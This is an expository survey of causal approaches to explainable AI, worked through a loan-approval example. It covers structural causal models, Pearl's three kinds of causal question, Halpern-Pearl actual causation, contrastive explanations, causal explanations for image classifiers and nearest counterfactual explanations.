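# Causal Models and Interactivity in Explanations of AI Systems

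## Why-questions about AI systems and the causal tools for answering them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. It goes back to the 1980s, when researchers built explanation facilities into expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest revived in the 2010s as lenders, hospitals and courts began using systems that learn from data. Such a system may combine millions of interdependent numbers, and even its developers often cannot tell from them why it produced a given output.

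The field has since produced many explanation methods, but there is little agreement on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers want to base explanations on causal models, which let a person calculate what would have happened if something had been different. Others want explanation to be an exchange in which the person asking can follow up, object, or ask about something else, and a few want both causal models and this kind of exchange.

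### Who asks, and what they want to know

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide loan applications, and a hospital uses one to flag early signs of disease. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who might ask about such systems into four groups. *Subjects*, such as rejected applicants and patients, are the people the decision is about, and they usually know little about the domain or the technology. They want to understand the decision, contest it or find grounds to trust it. *Operators*, such as doctors and loan officers, are experts in the domain but not the software, and have to decide whether to act on the output. *Validators*, such as auditors and compliance officers, know something of both and look for unfairness, fragility and breaches of regulation. *Developers* know the technology best and the domain least, and want to find and fix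 faults. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a developer takes part in an audit.

Developers, domain experts, regulators and end-users may all ask "why", but an answer that helps one can be useless to another. *GFGE* (2026) points out that a developer may need to inspect data quality, while a domain expert may only want to know whether a prediction fits what the profession already knows. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formal documentation that regulators and auditors require can directly conflict with the simplicity that end-users look for. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes the people who build a system, who ask whether it works as intended, from the people it judges, who ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. A bank could fully answer the builders' question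 without answering the applicant's.

### What people expect of an explanation

For a long time, XAI researchers relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller (2018) objected in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers and psychologists had studied this question for decades. The paper surveys more than 250 of their publications and draws out four findings that have shaped the field since.

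The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why P happened rather than Q, and they often leave Q, the contrast case, unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but not if it was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may be comparing the refusal with an approval, a smaller loan, or the loan a neighbour got last month. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no contrast case and call for the whole causal chain behind a plain fact. But they too think that people ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened, and an unwelcome decision from a machine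 is often unexpected.

People also explain selectively. An event has many causes, and a person explaining it picks one or two, with predictable biases. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a causal account comes with it. For example, telling an applicant that the bank turns down most people with her profile gives her a statistic but no reason. In one experiment that Miller describes, researchers tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide near a gate. The participants' gaze followed the path that a ball would have taken without the collision, which suggests that they judged the cause by simulating the alternative. The last finding is that explanation is social. People pass knowledge to one another, usually in conversation, and the explainer adapts the explanation to what the listener already seems to believe.

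These findings describe the explanations people give and accept, and people can accept explanations that are false. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. He also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification argues that a decision was good, and may reveal little about how the system reached it. For example, a bank could give its applicant an excellent justification for a refusal that its software produced for a different reason.

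Mittelstadt and colleagues used Miller's findings to criticise the methods then in use. Most of those methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one, often only near a single case. LIME, a well-known example, approximates the system around one decision with a linear formula and reports a weight for each input feature. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to models in science. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use it safely, but a layperson given a local approximation as an "explanation" does not know where it stops being accurate and can gain false confidence in the system as a whole.

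They illustrate the problem with a classifier of insects and spiders, borrowed from Miller. Someone who thinks a six-legged, four-winged creature is a bee will not change her mind if she hears that it has three wings, because it has probably lost one. If she hears that it has two wings, she may decide it is a fly. So the importance of wings depends on the size of the change. To conclude that it is a spider, she would need to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings, and separate weights for legs and wings cannot express this joint condition. Similarly, to measure how much salary contributed to a loan decision, a method has to compare the applicant's salary with another salary, and the choice of that salary can change the result substantially.

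A list of weights, then, does not explain why the system made one decision rather than another, takes no account of what the reader cares about, and gives the reader no way to respond. Mittelstadt and colleagues exempt from this criticism methods that return an altered version of the case that the system would have decided differently, though they warn that a single altered case may not address the reader's concern. They also concede that experts can use a local approximation to work out their own answers to "what if" questions. They recommend explanations that people can contest, partly because an explainer with something to hide could otherwise choose the explanation least likely to be challenged. Both works base their arguments on how people explain things to one another, and neither tested the recommended kind of AI explanation on users.

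### Structural causal models and the loan example

If people want to know what caused an outcome and what would have happened otherwise, an explainer needs a way to compute both. The usual tool is the structural causal model. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) traces it to the equations that econometricians wrote in the 1940s and 1950s, and defines it by two sets of variables and a set of functions. The first set, *U*, contains outside factors, which are background conditions that the model leaves unexplained. Each variable in the second set, *V*, has an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables and the outside factors. Once the outside factors have values, the equations determine all the other variables.

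Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper on how people can get an unfavourable decision reversed, supply an example small enough to work by hand. A bank approves a loan when

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000 dollars.

In the population that applies, people save about 30 per cent of what they earn, with individual differences:

savings = 0.3 × income + other factors.

One applicant has an annual income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short, so the bank refuses her. Thirty per cent of her income is 22,500, so other factors account for the remaining 2,500 of her savings. These might be a frugal temperament or a small inheritance, but the model represents only the size of their effect.

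The equals sign in the savings equation has a direction. The equation can be rearranged algebraically to give income in terms of savings, but the result would be false as a causal claim, because nobody's salary goes up when money arrives in their account. The direction matters when someone intervenes on a variable, which means setting its value from outside. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. Pearl writes this as *do*(*X* = *x*). If a relative pays 10,000 into the applicant's account, savings become 35,000 whatever the old equation implied, income stays at 75,000, and the total rises to 250,000. If her employer raises her income instead, the savings equation still holds, so her savings go up too.

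### Three kinds of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges questions in three levels according to the information needed to answer them.

| Kind of question | Everyday example | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Association: what goes with what? | What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? | Do applicants with large savings tend to have high incomes? |
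| Intervention: what happens if we act? | Will aspirin cure my headache? | If every applicant's income became 90,000, what share would the bank approve? |
| Counterfactual: what would have happened in this case? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would the bank have approved this applicant had her income been 90,000? |

An association alone does not show what an intervention would do. An applicant's 35,000 in savings suggests that she earns well, because high earners save more, but paying that sum into her account would not raise her salary. Pearl makes the same point about shops. Past sales data alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because earlier price rises may have happened in quite different market conditions.

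The gap between interventional and counterfactual questions is smaller but still matters. If every applicant's income is set to 90,000, each person's savings become 27,000 plus that person's other factors. The total is then 225,000 plus five times the other factors, so the bank approves everyone whose other factors are zero or more and refuses the rest. This gives the proportion of applicants who would be approved. An applicant who wants to know whether she would be approved needs a yes or a no, which has to be calculated from her own other factors. Experiments on groups cannot generally settle such questions because, as Pearl notes, no one can see how patients who have already had a drug would have fared without it. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions lower in the hierarchy, but data from a lower level are not enough to answer questions at a higher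 one.

Miller matches these levels to everyday questions. Answering a "what" question requires associations, a "how" question requires interventions, and a "why" question requires counterfactuals. He also warns that writers on explanation sometimes use "counterfactual" both for an alternative to the cause (a higher income), which is its meaning in causal reasoning, and for an alternative to the outcome (an approval), which is the contrast case in a why-question.

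### Computing what would have happened

Pearl's procedure for evaluating a structural counterfactual has three steps. The following example applies them to the question of whether the bank would have approved the applicant if her income had been 90,000.

1. **Infer the outside factors** from what actually happened (Pearl calls this abduction). With income at 75,000 and savings at 25,000, her other factors are 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
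2. **Intervene** (action). Replace whatever determined her income with the constant 90,000, and keep the savings equation.
3. **Recompute** (prediction). Her savings would have been 27,000 + 2,500 = 29,500, and her total 90,000 + 147,500 = 237,500. The bank would have approved the loan.

Pearl writes *Y<sub>x</sub>*(*u*) for the value *Y* would have had in situation *u* if *X* had been *x*. He defines it as the solution for *Y* after the constant *x* replaces the equation for *X*. The first step finds *u*, and the other two make this replacement and solve for *Y*.

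The order of the steps explains a familiar puzzle about conditionals. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl argues that listeners to the first sentence keep the known fact of the death and revise other beliefs to fit it, while listeners to the second go back to before the death, remove Oswald's shot, and work out what would have followed. The same difference appears in the loan example. If the applicant's income really *was* 90,000 and the bank refused her, something else must explain the refusal, perhaps lower savings than the file shows. If her income *had been* 90,000, the bank would not have refused her.

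The arithmetic gives a single answer only because the example meets the conditions that Karimi and colleagues state. There are no hidden common causes, and someone knows the equations in full and can run them backwards from the observed values to the outside factors. If several values of the outside factors fit the facts, the first step gives each a probability, and the answer to the counterfactual is also a probability. The method also holds the outside factors fixed when it makes the change. If the applicant's extra 2,500 came from evening work that she would have given up in a better-paid post, the prediction of 29,500 in savings is wrong, and the two equations give no way to detect the error.

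### Three causal systems behind one decision

The calculation above combined the savings equation, which describes how people live, with the approval rule, which describes what the bank's software does with the numbers it receives. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it concerns crucial and easily overlooked, and the loan example shows what goes wrong when someone overlooks it. Suppose a bank employee changes the applicant's income from 75,000 to 90,000, leaves savings at 25,000 and runs the software again. The total is 90,000 + 125,000 = 215,000, and the software still refuses the loan. The employee's test gives the answer *no* to the question "Would a higher income have made the difference?", while the three-step calculation gave *yes*.

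Both answers are correct, but they describe different systems. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, mark this difference with separate symbols for a person's true features and the inputs to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an intervention on the inputs makes them differ, as when the form shows 90,000 while the woman still earns 75,000. Within the technical system, the inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer, so one can study how the inputs affect the output without a theory of how people save.

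An auditor who wants to know how the rule treats income should therefore change the input. An applicant considering a better-paid job needs the model of the world, because her savings will change too. Anyone with access to the software can check a claim about how it maps inputs to output by running it, but the 30 per cent figure is an estimate about human behaviour and may be wrong for her.

The third system lies inside the software. Two programs can implement the bank's rule in different ways. One multiplies savings by five to get 125,000, then adds income. The other adds income and savings to get 100,000, then adds four times savings. They give the same result for every possible applicant, so no test that varies only the inputs can tell them apart. But if an engineer sets the intermediate quantity to zero, the first program returns 75,000 and the second returns 100,000. Nobody would need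 this test for such a simple formula, but a neural network's developers did not write its intermediate steps and may not understand them, so how the network reaches its output is a research subject of its own. The same formalism applies here. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) treats the layers of a network as the variables of a structural causal model and the particular input as its outside factors.

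The three kinds of question recur at this level. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher may find that certain activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, predict whether it will refuse. This is an association, and it could arise because an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher has evidence about an intervention on the prompts tested. An example of a counterfactual question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had got past its safeguards. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often gather evidence of associations but describe it in interventional or counterfactual terms.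 Software is easier to test than patients or loan applicants because an engineer can rerun it on the same input with one quantity altered. The rerun shows what the edit did on that input, but not whether the edited numbers represent the concept the researcher named them after.

Karimi, the loan paper's first author, goes further and argues that every question in XAI is ultimately about a causal model. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the world, a question about feature weights concerns the software, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns a particular decision. In the loan example, answering that last question takes both the savings equation and the approval rule. His two theorems state that the true causal model is enough to answer all six types of question he distinguishes, and that anyone with a wrong model will get at least one type wrong. The theorems are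 less powerful than they sound, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and the second theorem assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six types. He replies that the results set an ideal to measure methods against, much as statisticians measure a classifier against the best possible one without ever having it. He also allows that plain associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot a pattern or an anomaly.

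Even those who accept the ideal face two difficulties. First, people often reason about objects and forces, and a thought such as "what if this object hadn't been there?" is hard to translate into equations over a fixed list of variables. Second, the model itself is hard to obtain. A hidden common cause can make one variable appear to drive another, and even unlimited observational data may fit several causal structures equally well. A bank with a million records of income and savings could establish that the two rise together, but it could not tell which drives the other without an experiment or some further assumption.

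## Which causes an explanation should cite

Even an explainer with the right causal model has to choose which of an outcome's many causes to mention. The traditional way to identify causes, familiar from law, is the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test works for the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Another 5,000 in savings would have brought her total to 225,000, so her savings were a cause of the refusal. By the same test, her income was also a cause.

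### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a different lender approves anyone who has a high income or high savings, and an applicant has both. Assume for now that her income has no effect on her savings. If either had been low, the other would still have got her the loan. Neither passes the but-for test, so the approval appears to have no cause. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination.

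The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by applying it under a contingency, meaning an assumption about the other variables. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of their definition. The 2001 and 2005 versions let the modeller set other variables to values they did not actually have. If this applicant's savings had been low, the decision would have depended on her income, so her high income is a cause. Her high savings are a cause by the same reasoning. To limit this freedom, both versions also require the outcome to stay the same under these changes as long as the supposed cause keeps its actual value.

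Halpern's 2015 version is simpler, because it only lets the modeller freeze other variables at the values they really had. An event, which may combine several facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the event and the outcome both happened;
2. there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they had kept their actual values and the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened;
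3. no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

When the set is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sums up the idea by treating A as a cause of B if A passes the but-for test conditional on some suitable fact.

For the applicant who has both, changing her income while her savings stay high would not change the decision, so her income is not a cause by itself. The same is true of her savings. Changing both would bring a refusal, so the combination is the cause and each fact is part of it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) follows Halpern's convention of counting a part of a cause as a cause, which gives the same verdict as the older versions of the definition. One advantage of keeping the distinction is that the 2015 definition then separates this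 lending rule from one that requires both a high income and high savings, under which each would be a cause by itself. The older versions do not separate the two rules.

Freezing variables is useful when one cause takes effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. A lender's software can have the same structure if it checks income first and checks savings only when the income check fails. If an applicant has enough of both, the savings check never runs. With that fact frozen, she would get no loan if her income were too low, so her income is a cause. Freezing any variable at its actual value would not make the loan depend on her savings, so they are not a cause, even though they would have secured the loan if the income check had failed.

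### What the listener already knows

A fact can be a cause of an outcome and still explain nothing to the person asking. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to a listener, whose knowledge they represent as the set of situations she considers possible. A fact explains an outcome to her under four conditions:

1. She accepts that the outcome happened. It occurs in every situation she considers possible.
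2. In each of those situations where the fact is true, it is a cause of the outcome. At this step it may still contain superfluous parts.
3. It contains nothing superfluous. No part of it would meet the second condition alone.
4. It is news to her. She considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has 25,000 in savings. Learning that amount explains the refusal to a loan officer who knows the bank's formula but has not opened her file. It explains nothing to the applicant, who already knows what she has saved, although her savings are a cause of the refusal in either case. She does not know that the bank multiplies savings by five and requires a total of 225,000.

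Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include a piece of the causal model, and they illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Gärdenfors. Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. Their formal definition does not fully allow for such cases, because it still requires the listener to be unsure of the fact itself, and the applicant is sure of her savings.

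The definition also separates causes from explanations, because a cause may be only part of an explanation. If a forest burns down only when two arsonists both drop matches, each match is a cause. But naming one arsonist leaves the listener wondering who else was involved, so for someone who had suspected lightning or a campfire, only the pair explains the fire. People sometimes accept less than a full explanation. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" explains her tan only if it was sunny there. If the listener puts the chance of that at 90 per cent, Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

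This approach represents the listener only as a set of possibilities, whereas *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts from communication.

### Why this rather than that

The four conditions account for what the listener knows but not for what she expected to happen instead. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adds this contrast case to the same formalism. It starts from the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to not-Q. Miller turns this into two sets of values for the same variables. The actual values helped to cause P, the alternative values would have helped to cause Q in some hypothetical situation, and no variable has the same value in both sets.

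His main example is the classifier of insects and spiders that Mittelstadt and colleagues borrowed from his survey. Three of its categories look like this:

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |

When the classifier labels an image "bee", all five features are actual causes, because changing any one of them would have changed the output. Someone who asks "why a bee rather than a fly?" needs only two of them. The animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If the question is "why a bee rather than a beetle?", the answer should also cite the number of eyes.

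The contrast can also change the answer completely. Suppose the bank in the loan example changes what happens when an applicant's total falls below 225,000. The software now sends her file to a human reviewer if she has been a customer for at least five years, and refuses her otherwise. The applicant with a total of 200,000 has been a customer for two years.

Income, savings and years as a customer are all but-for causes of the applicant's refusal, so the bank needs a contrast case to tell which of them she is asking about. If she asks "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the bank should cite her finances, for instance that she had 25,000 in savings and needed 30,000. Her two years as a customer are irrelevant to that question, since twenty years would not have got her approved. If she asks "Why did you refuse me rather than send my file to a reviewer?", the bank should cite the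 two years. Savings of 30,000 would not have sent her file to a reviewer, because the software would have approved her outright.

Miller treats a question such as "why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?" separately because both events happened, so the explainer can compare the two files instead of imagining a hypothetical case. If the neighbour also earns 75,000 but has 31,000 in savings, the answer is the difference in savings. If the bank updated its software between the two applications, the difference may be in the formula, which Miller's definition also covers.

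### What-if questions, sufficiency and dependence

The philosopher James Woodward sets a more demanding standard, which Beckers (2022) tries to formalize in *Causal Explanations and XAI*. Woodward says an explanation should let people answer what he calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". It has to show how various changes to the factors it cites would have affected the outcome.

"Your savings were too low" hardly meets this standard. If the bank discloses its formula, the applicant can work out that savings of 30,000 would have been enough. An income of 100,000 would also have been enough if her savings had stayed at 25,000, as nearest counterfactual explanations assume. If her savings had risen with her income, as the savings equation predicts, an income of 85,000 would have been enough, because her savings would then have been 28,000 and her total exactly 225,000.

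Beckers adds that an explanation must name the variables that nobody may interfere with. An applicant who hears that an income of 85,000 would have been enough might take a better-paid job, spend some of her savings and be refused again. The bank should tell her that the figure assumes her savings will still depend on her income in the same way.

Beckers also distinguishes a *sufficient explanation*, which gives conditions that guarantee an output, from a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a change that would have altered it. One applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, of which 50,000 was an initial deposit. Her income alone guarantees approval, because it exceeds the threshold of 225,000 without any savings counted. But the approval does not depend on her income, because with no income she would still have had the deposit, which the bank counts as 250,000.

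Beckers places actual causes between the two. A fact is an actual cause, relative to some alternative, if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with nothing superfluous in it and the alternative could not have taken its place. An income of 250,000 *rather than 200,000* is an actual cause of the approval, since 200,000 would not have been enough by itself. Knowing this would help the applicant if she were thinking of taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending all her savings. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Halpern's definition lacks this sufficiency requirement, and Beckers's work adds it.

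Beckers proves that if the inputs do not affect one another, the different notions of sufficiency coincide, and so do the different notions of dependence. Much work on explaining AI systems makes this assumption about inputs, but Beckers thinks it rarely holds.

### Actual causes of a classifier's output

Researchers have begun to apply these definitions to real classifiers. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that they can do this without seeing inside the system, by changing an input and observing the output.

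*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a later definition by Halpern that requires both sufficiency and necessity. A set of pixels explains the label "cat" if fixing those pixels produces the label in every image under consideration, and if at least one of them is part of an actual cause wherever the pixels and the label occur together. The set must also contain no unnecessary pixels. This version no longer requires the explanation to tell the listener something new. One photograph can have several explanations, such as the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern criticise an earlier adaptation of the definition because it counts only all of these parts together as an explanation.

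Chockler and Halpern also ask what would explain the label "no tumour" on a brain scan. Tumours are so rare in the general population that a scan with almost any given pixel is very likely to be clear, so that pixel alone would count as a good explanation. They propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring near-certainty. An explanation then has to cover all the most likely tumour sites, much as a radiologist would point to the most suspicious regions and say why each is harmless. When they wrote, no tool could produce such an explanation, because the tools ranked pixels by importance and every pixel is equally important when there is no tumour.

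An explanation can meet the formal definition and still make little sense to a person. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybird that was enough for a widely used classifier to return the right label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt". In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels produced the right label with 4 per cent confidence, compared with 60 per cent for the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler use causal explanations to find out what the classifier responds to, and do not claim that these explanations are easier to interpret than others.

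Both papers treat pixels as independent of one another, but facts about people usually are not. The lender who accepts either a high income or high savings might have an applicant whose savings are high only because her income is high. If her income had been low, her savings would have been low too, and the lender would have refused her. In this case, her income is a cause by the ordinary but-for test, and her savings are not part of any cause. A tool that treated the two inputs as independent would wrongly report both.

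*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a method that takes a neural network and a causal model of its yes-or-no inputs, and returns every minimal actual cause of a prediction. In a case study of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Of the reported causes, 14.9 per cent were spurious according to the causal model that the researchers supplied, so this figure depends on that model's accuracy. Across the paper's experiments, 68.7 per cent of cases had more than one minimal cause, and an auditor using a tool that stops at the first would miss the others.

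### Must explanations be causal and contrastive?

One argument for causal explanations is that the alternatives fail. If an explanation only has to make the outcome more probable, a falling barometer counts as a good explanation of the rain. Halpern and Pearl object that pushing the barometer back up would not stop the rain. Beckers gives a similar example in which people with more than a million in savings tend to rent a safety deposit box, so a learned model predicts loan approval for anyone with a box. It would be absurd to advise a refused applicant to rent one.

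Yet if the bank's software does use the box as an input, an auditor needs to know. Beckers classes such explanations of a model's behaviour as associational. Janzing and colleagues, however, treat the software as a causal system of its own, and in their sense these explanations are causal because changing the input changes the output. The example therefore doesn't count against requiring causal explanations, provided that the explainer says whether the cause operates in the world or in the software.

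Contrastive explanations may not be a distinct kind of explanation. The philosopher Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary question about a single fact, "P and not Q". Miller reports that Ruben defines a contrastive explanation as a conjunction drawn from the histories of the two events, which also suggests two ordinary explanations side by side. Lipton replied that explaining "P and not Q" takes far more information than the questioner wants. Miller illustrates this reply with someone who knows only how many wings the animal being classified has. She cannot fully explain why the classifier returned "bee", but she can correctly say that it returned "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has four wings.

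Lipton's reply shows that contrastive questions are easier to answer, but not that they need a new kind of cause. One of Miller's own theorems suggests they do not. Under its assumption that exactly one of P and Q must happen, the contrastive causes of P rather than Q are the ordinary actual causes of P. On this reading, contrast is a way of selecting among ordinary causes. An explainer who knows the contrast case can leave most of them out, and the bank with the human reviewer needs to know the contrast case before it can give a useful answer.

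A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and the same result holds for the lender who accepts either a high income or high savings. Four models of this lender give the same decisions but different causes. If the model includes only income, savings and the decision, the cause is the combination of high income and high savings. Adding a variable for "approved on savings alone" makes income the only cause, and adding one for "approved on income alone" instead makes savings the only cause. With both of these variables and a third for "approved on both", income and savings are each a full cause.

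Halpern considers this a strength, because adding a variable for how something came about shows that the modeller cares how it came about. That is reasonable when the person seeking the explanation builds the model, but less reassuring when the lender builds it and would prefer to cite one cause over another. An auditor can check whether a program really has a separate savings step, but can't check a model of how people earn and save in this way.

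Some verdicts about what caused an event seem wrong however carefully the modeller chooses the variables. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than the equations, and adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. The ranking rules out causes that show up only in bizarre scenarios, such as a train that takes neither of two open tracks. But the modeller then also has to choose what counts as normal. Researchers also disagree on how to define causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal definition as elusive and notes that some authors now argue for having several. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful.

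Actual causes are hard to compute. A search for a cause can change each variable, freeze it at its actual value or let it follow its equation, so 28 variables allow 3<sup>28</sup>, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is an actual cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Actual causes are still easier to compute under the 2015 definition than under its predecessors. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that some other kinds of explanation take only linear time to check, while checking others is co-NP-complete, which is comparable in difficulty to NP-complete.

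One way to speed up the search is to rule out many combinations at once. Strobel and colleagues discard whole groups when they can prove that no combination in them would change the prediction, and they found every minimal cause in models of up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. That may be enough for a loan form, but an image has many thousands of pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, therefore compute approximate explanations, and Kelly and Chockler, building on the same tool, need about six seconds per image. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) also uses approximation and lets the user adjust the precision. An approximate search may return more pixels than necessary, which matters little to a developer looking for faults. It may also miss a cause that an applicant could have challenged, which matters more.

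## Explanations that name the smallest change to the input

Instead of searching for every actual cause of a refusal, a bank can give a much shorter answer, such as "You would have got the loan if your savings had been 30,000." *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations of this kind, which have since become one of the main methods in XAI. A nearest counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would change the system's output. To find one, the bank only needs to run its software on altered versions of the applicant's data. It doesn't need a causal model of how people earn and save, or an understanding of how the software works internally.

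In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) lists the three purposes that Wachter and her co-authors had in mind. An explanation should help a person understand why the system made its decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what could change to get a better result next time. One sentence about savings may serve only some of these purposes.

### The quantity to minimise

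Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the software's calculation and *y′* the output she wanted. The method searches for altered data *x′* that keep this sum small:

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term measures how far the output for the altered data is from *y′*, the output she wanted. The term *d* is the distance between the altered data and her real data, and the number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to *d*. If λ is small, the search can produce data almost identical to hers that the bank would still refuse. The method therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*, and returns the nearest data that achieve this.

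In the loan example, *f* is income plus five times savings. The applicant's total is 200,000 and she needs 225,000. She could reach it by raising her income from 75,000 to 100,000, by raising her savings from 25,000 to 30,000, or by raising both, for example to an income of 87,500 and savings of 27,500. All of these give exactly the output she wanted, so the squared term is zero and which one she is told about depends only on the distance.

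### How the choice of distance decides the answer

The simplest distance adds up the changes in dollars. She would need to raise her savings by 5,000 or her income by 25,000, so the bank tells her about savings. If the bank measures the straight-line distance instead, the smallest change raises her income by about 962 and her savings by about 4,808. The bank would then tell her that both fell short, although raising her savings by 5,000 would have been enough on its own.

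Adding up dollars makes little sense when the inputs include age or years as a customer. Wachter and her co-authors therefore recommend dividing each change by how much that input usually varies between people:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x′*<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

MAD<sub>*k*</sub>, the median absolute deviation of input *k*, is the median of people's distances from the input's median value. Relative to this measure, a change of 5,000 is small if people commonly differ by 20,000 and large if they commonly differ by 2,000.

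Minimizing this distance tends to change few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. Each extra dollar of income moves the applicant's total by one dollar, and each extra dollar of savings moves it by five. For each input, every extra dollar adds the same amount of distance, however large the change. The smallest change therefore uses only the input that can close the gap with less distance. Which input that is depends on the people the bank uses for comparison. The spreads in this table are invented, and the lending rule and the applicant are the same in every row.

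| Comparison group | Typical spread of income | Typical spread of savings | Distance if income rises by 25,000 | Distance if savings rise by 5,000 | What the applicant hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20,000 | 8,000 | 1.25 | 0.625 | Savings of 30,000 |
| Applicants who have only begun to save | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Income of 100,000 |
| A group between these | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either, or any mixture |

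The mathematics doesn't determine which of these groups is right. A bank that wants deposits could choose a group that leads it to recommend saving, and its explanation would still be true.

In the last row, infinitely many changes are equally near. With real systems, many quite different changes may be almost equally small, and a program returns whichever one it finds first. Wachter and her co-authors suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. This helps the applicant, who may find it easier to save than to get a raise, but it also reveals more about how the software works. If she knows that the rule adds up income and some multiple of savings, she can work out from the two answers "an income of 100,000" and "savings of 30,000" that the multiple is five and the threshold is 225,000. A more complicated model would take many more answers to reconstruct, but lenders who regard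 their formulas as trade secrets still have a reason to give only one counterfactual.

A small change to the input can also be impossible to make. Wachter and her co-authors tried their method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their entrance test scores, earlier grades and race. One of the resulting counterfactuals combined a higher test score with being white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that race affects the prediction, which is good evidence for someone who wants to contest the system.

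### What the software's response establishes

The bank can check a nearest counterfactual by entering the altered data and looking at the output. Like the bank employee's test with an income of 90,000, this check shows how the software responds to an input, not what would have happened if the applicant's life had been different.

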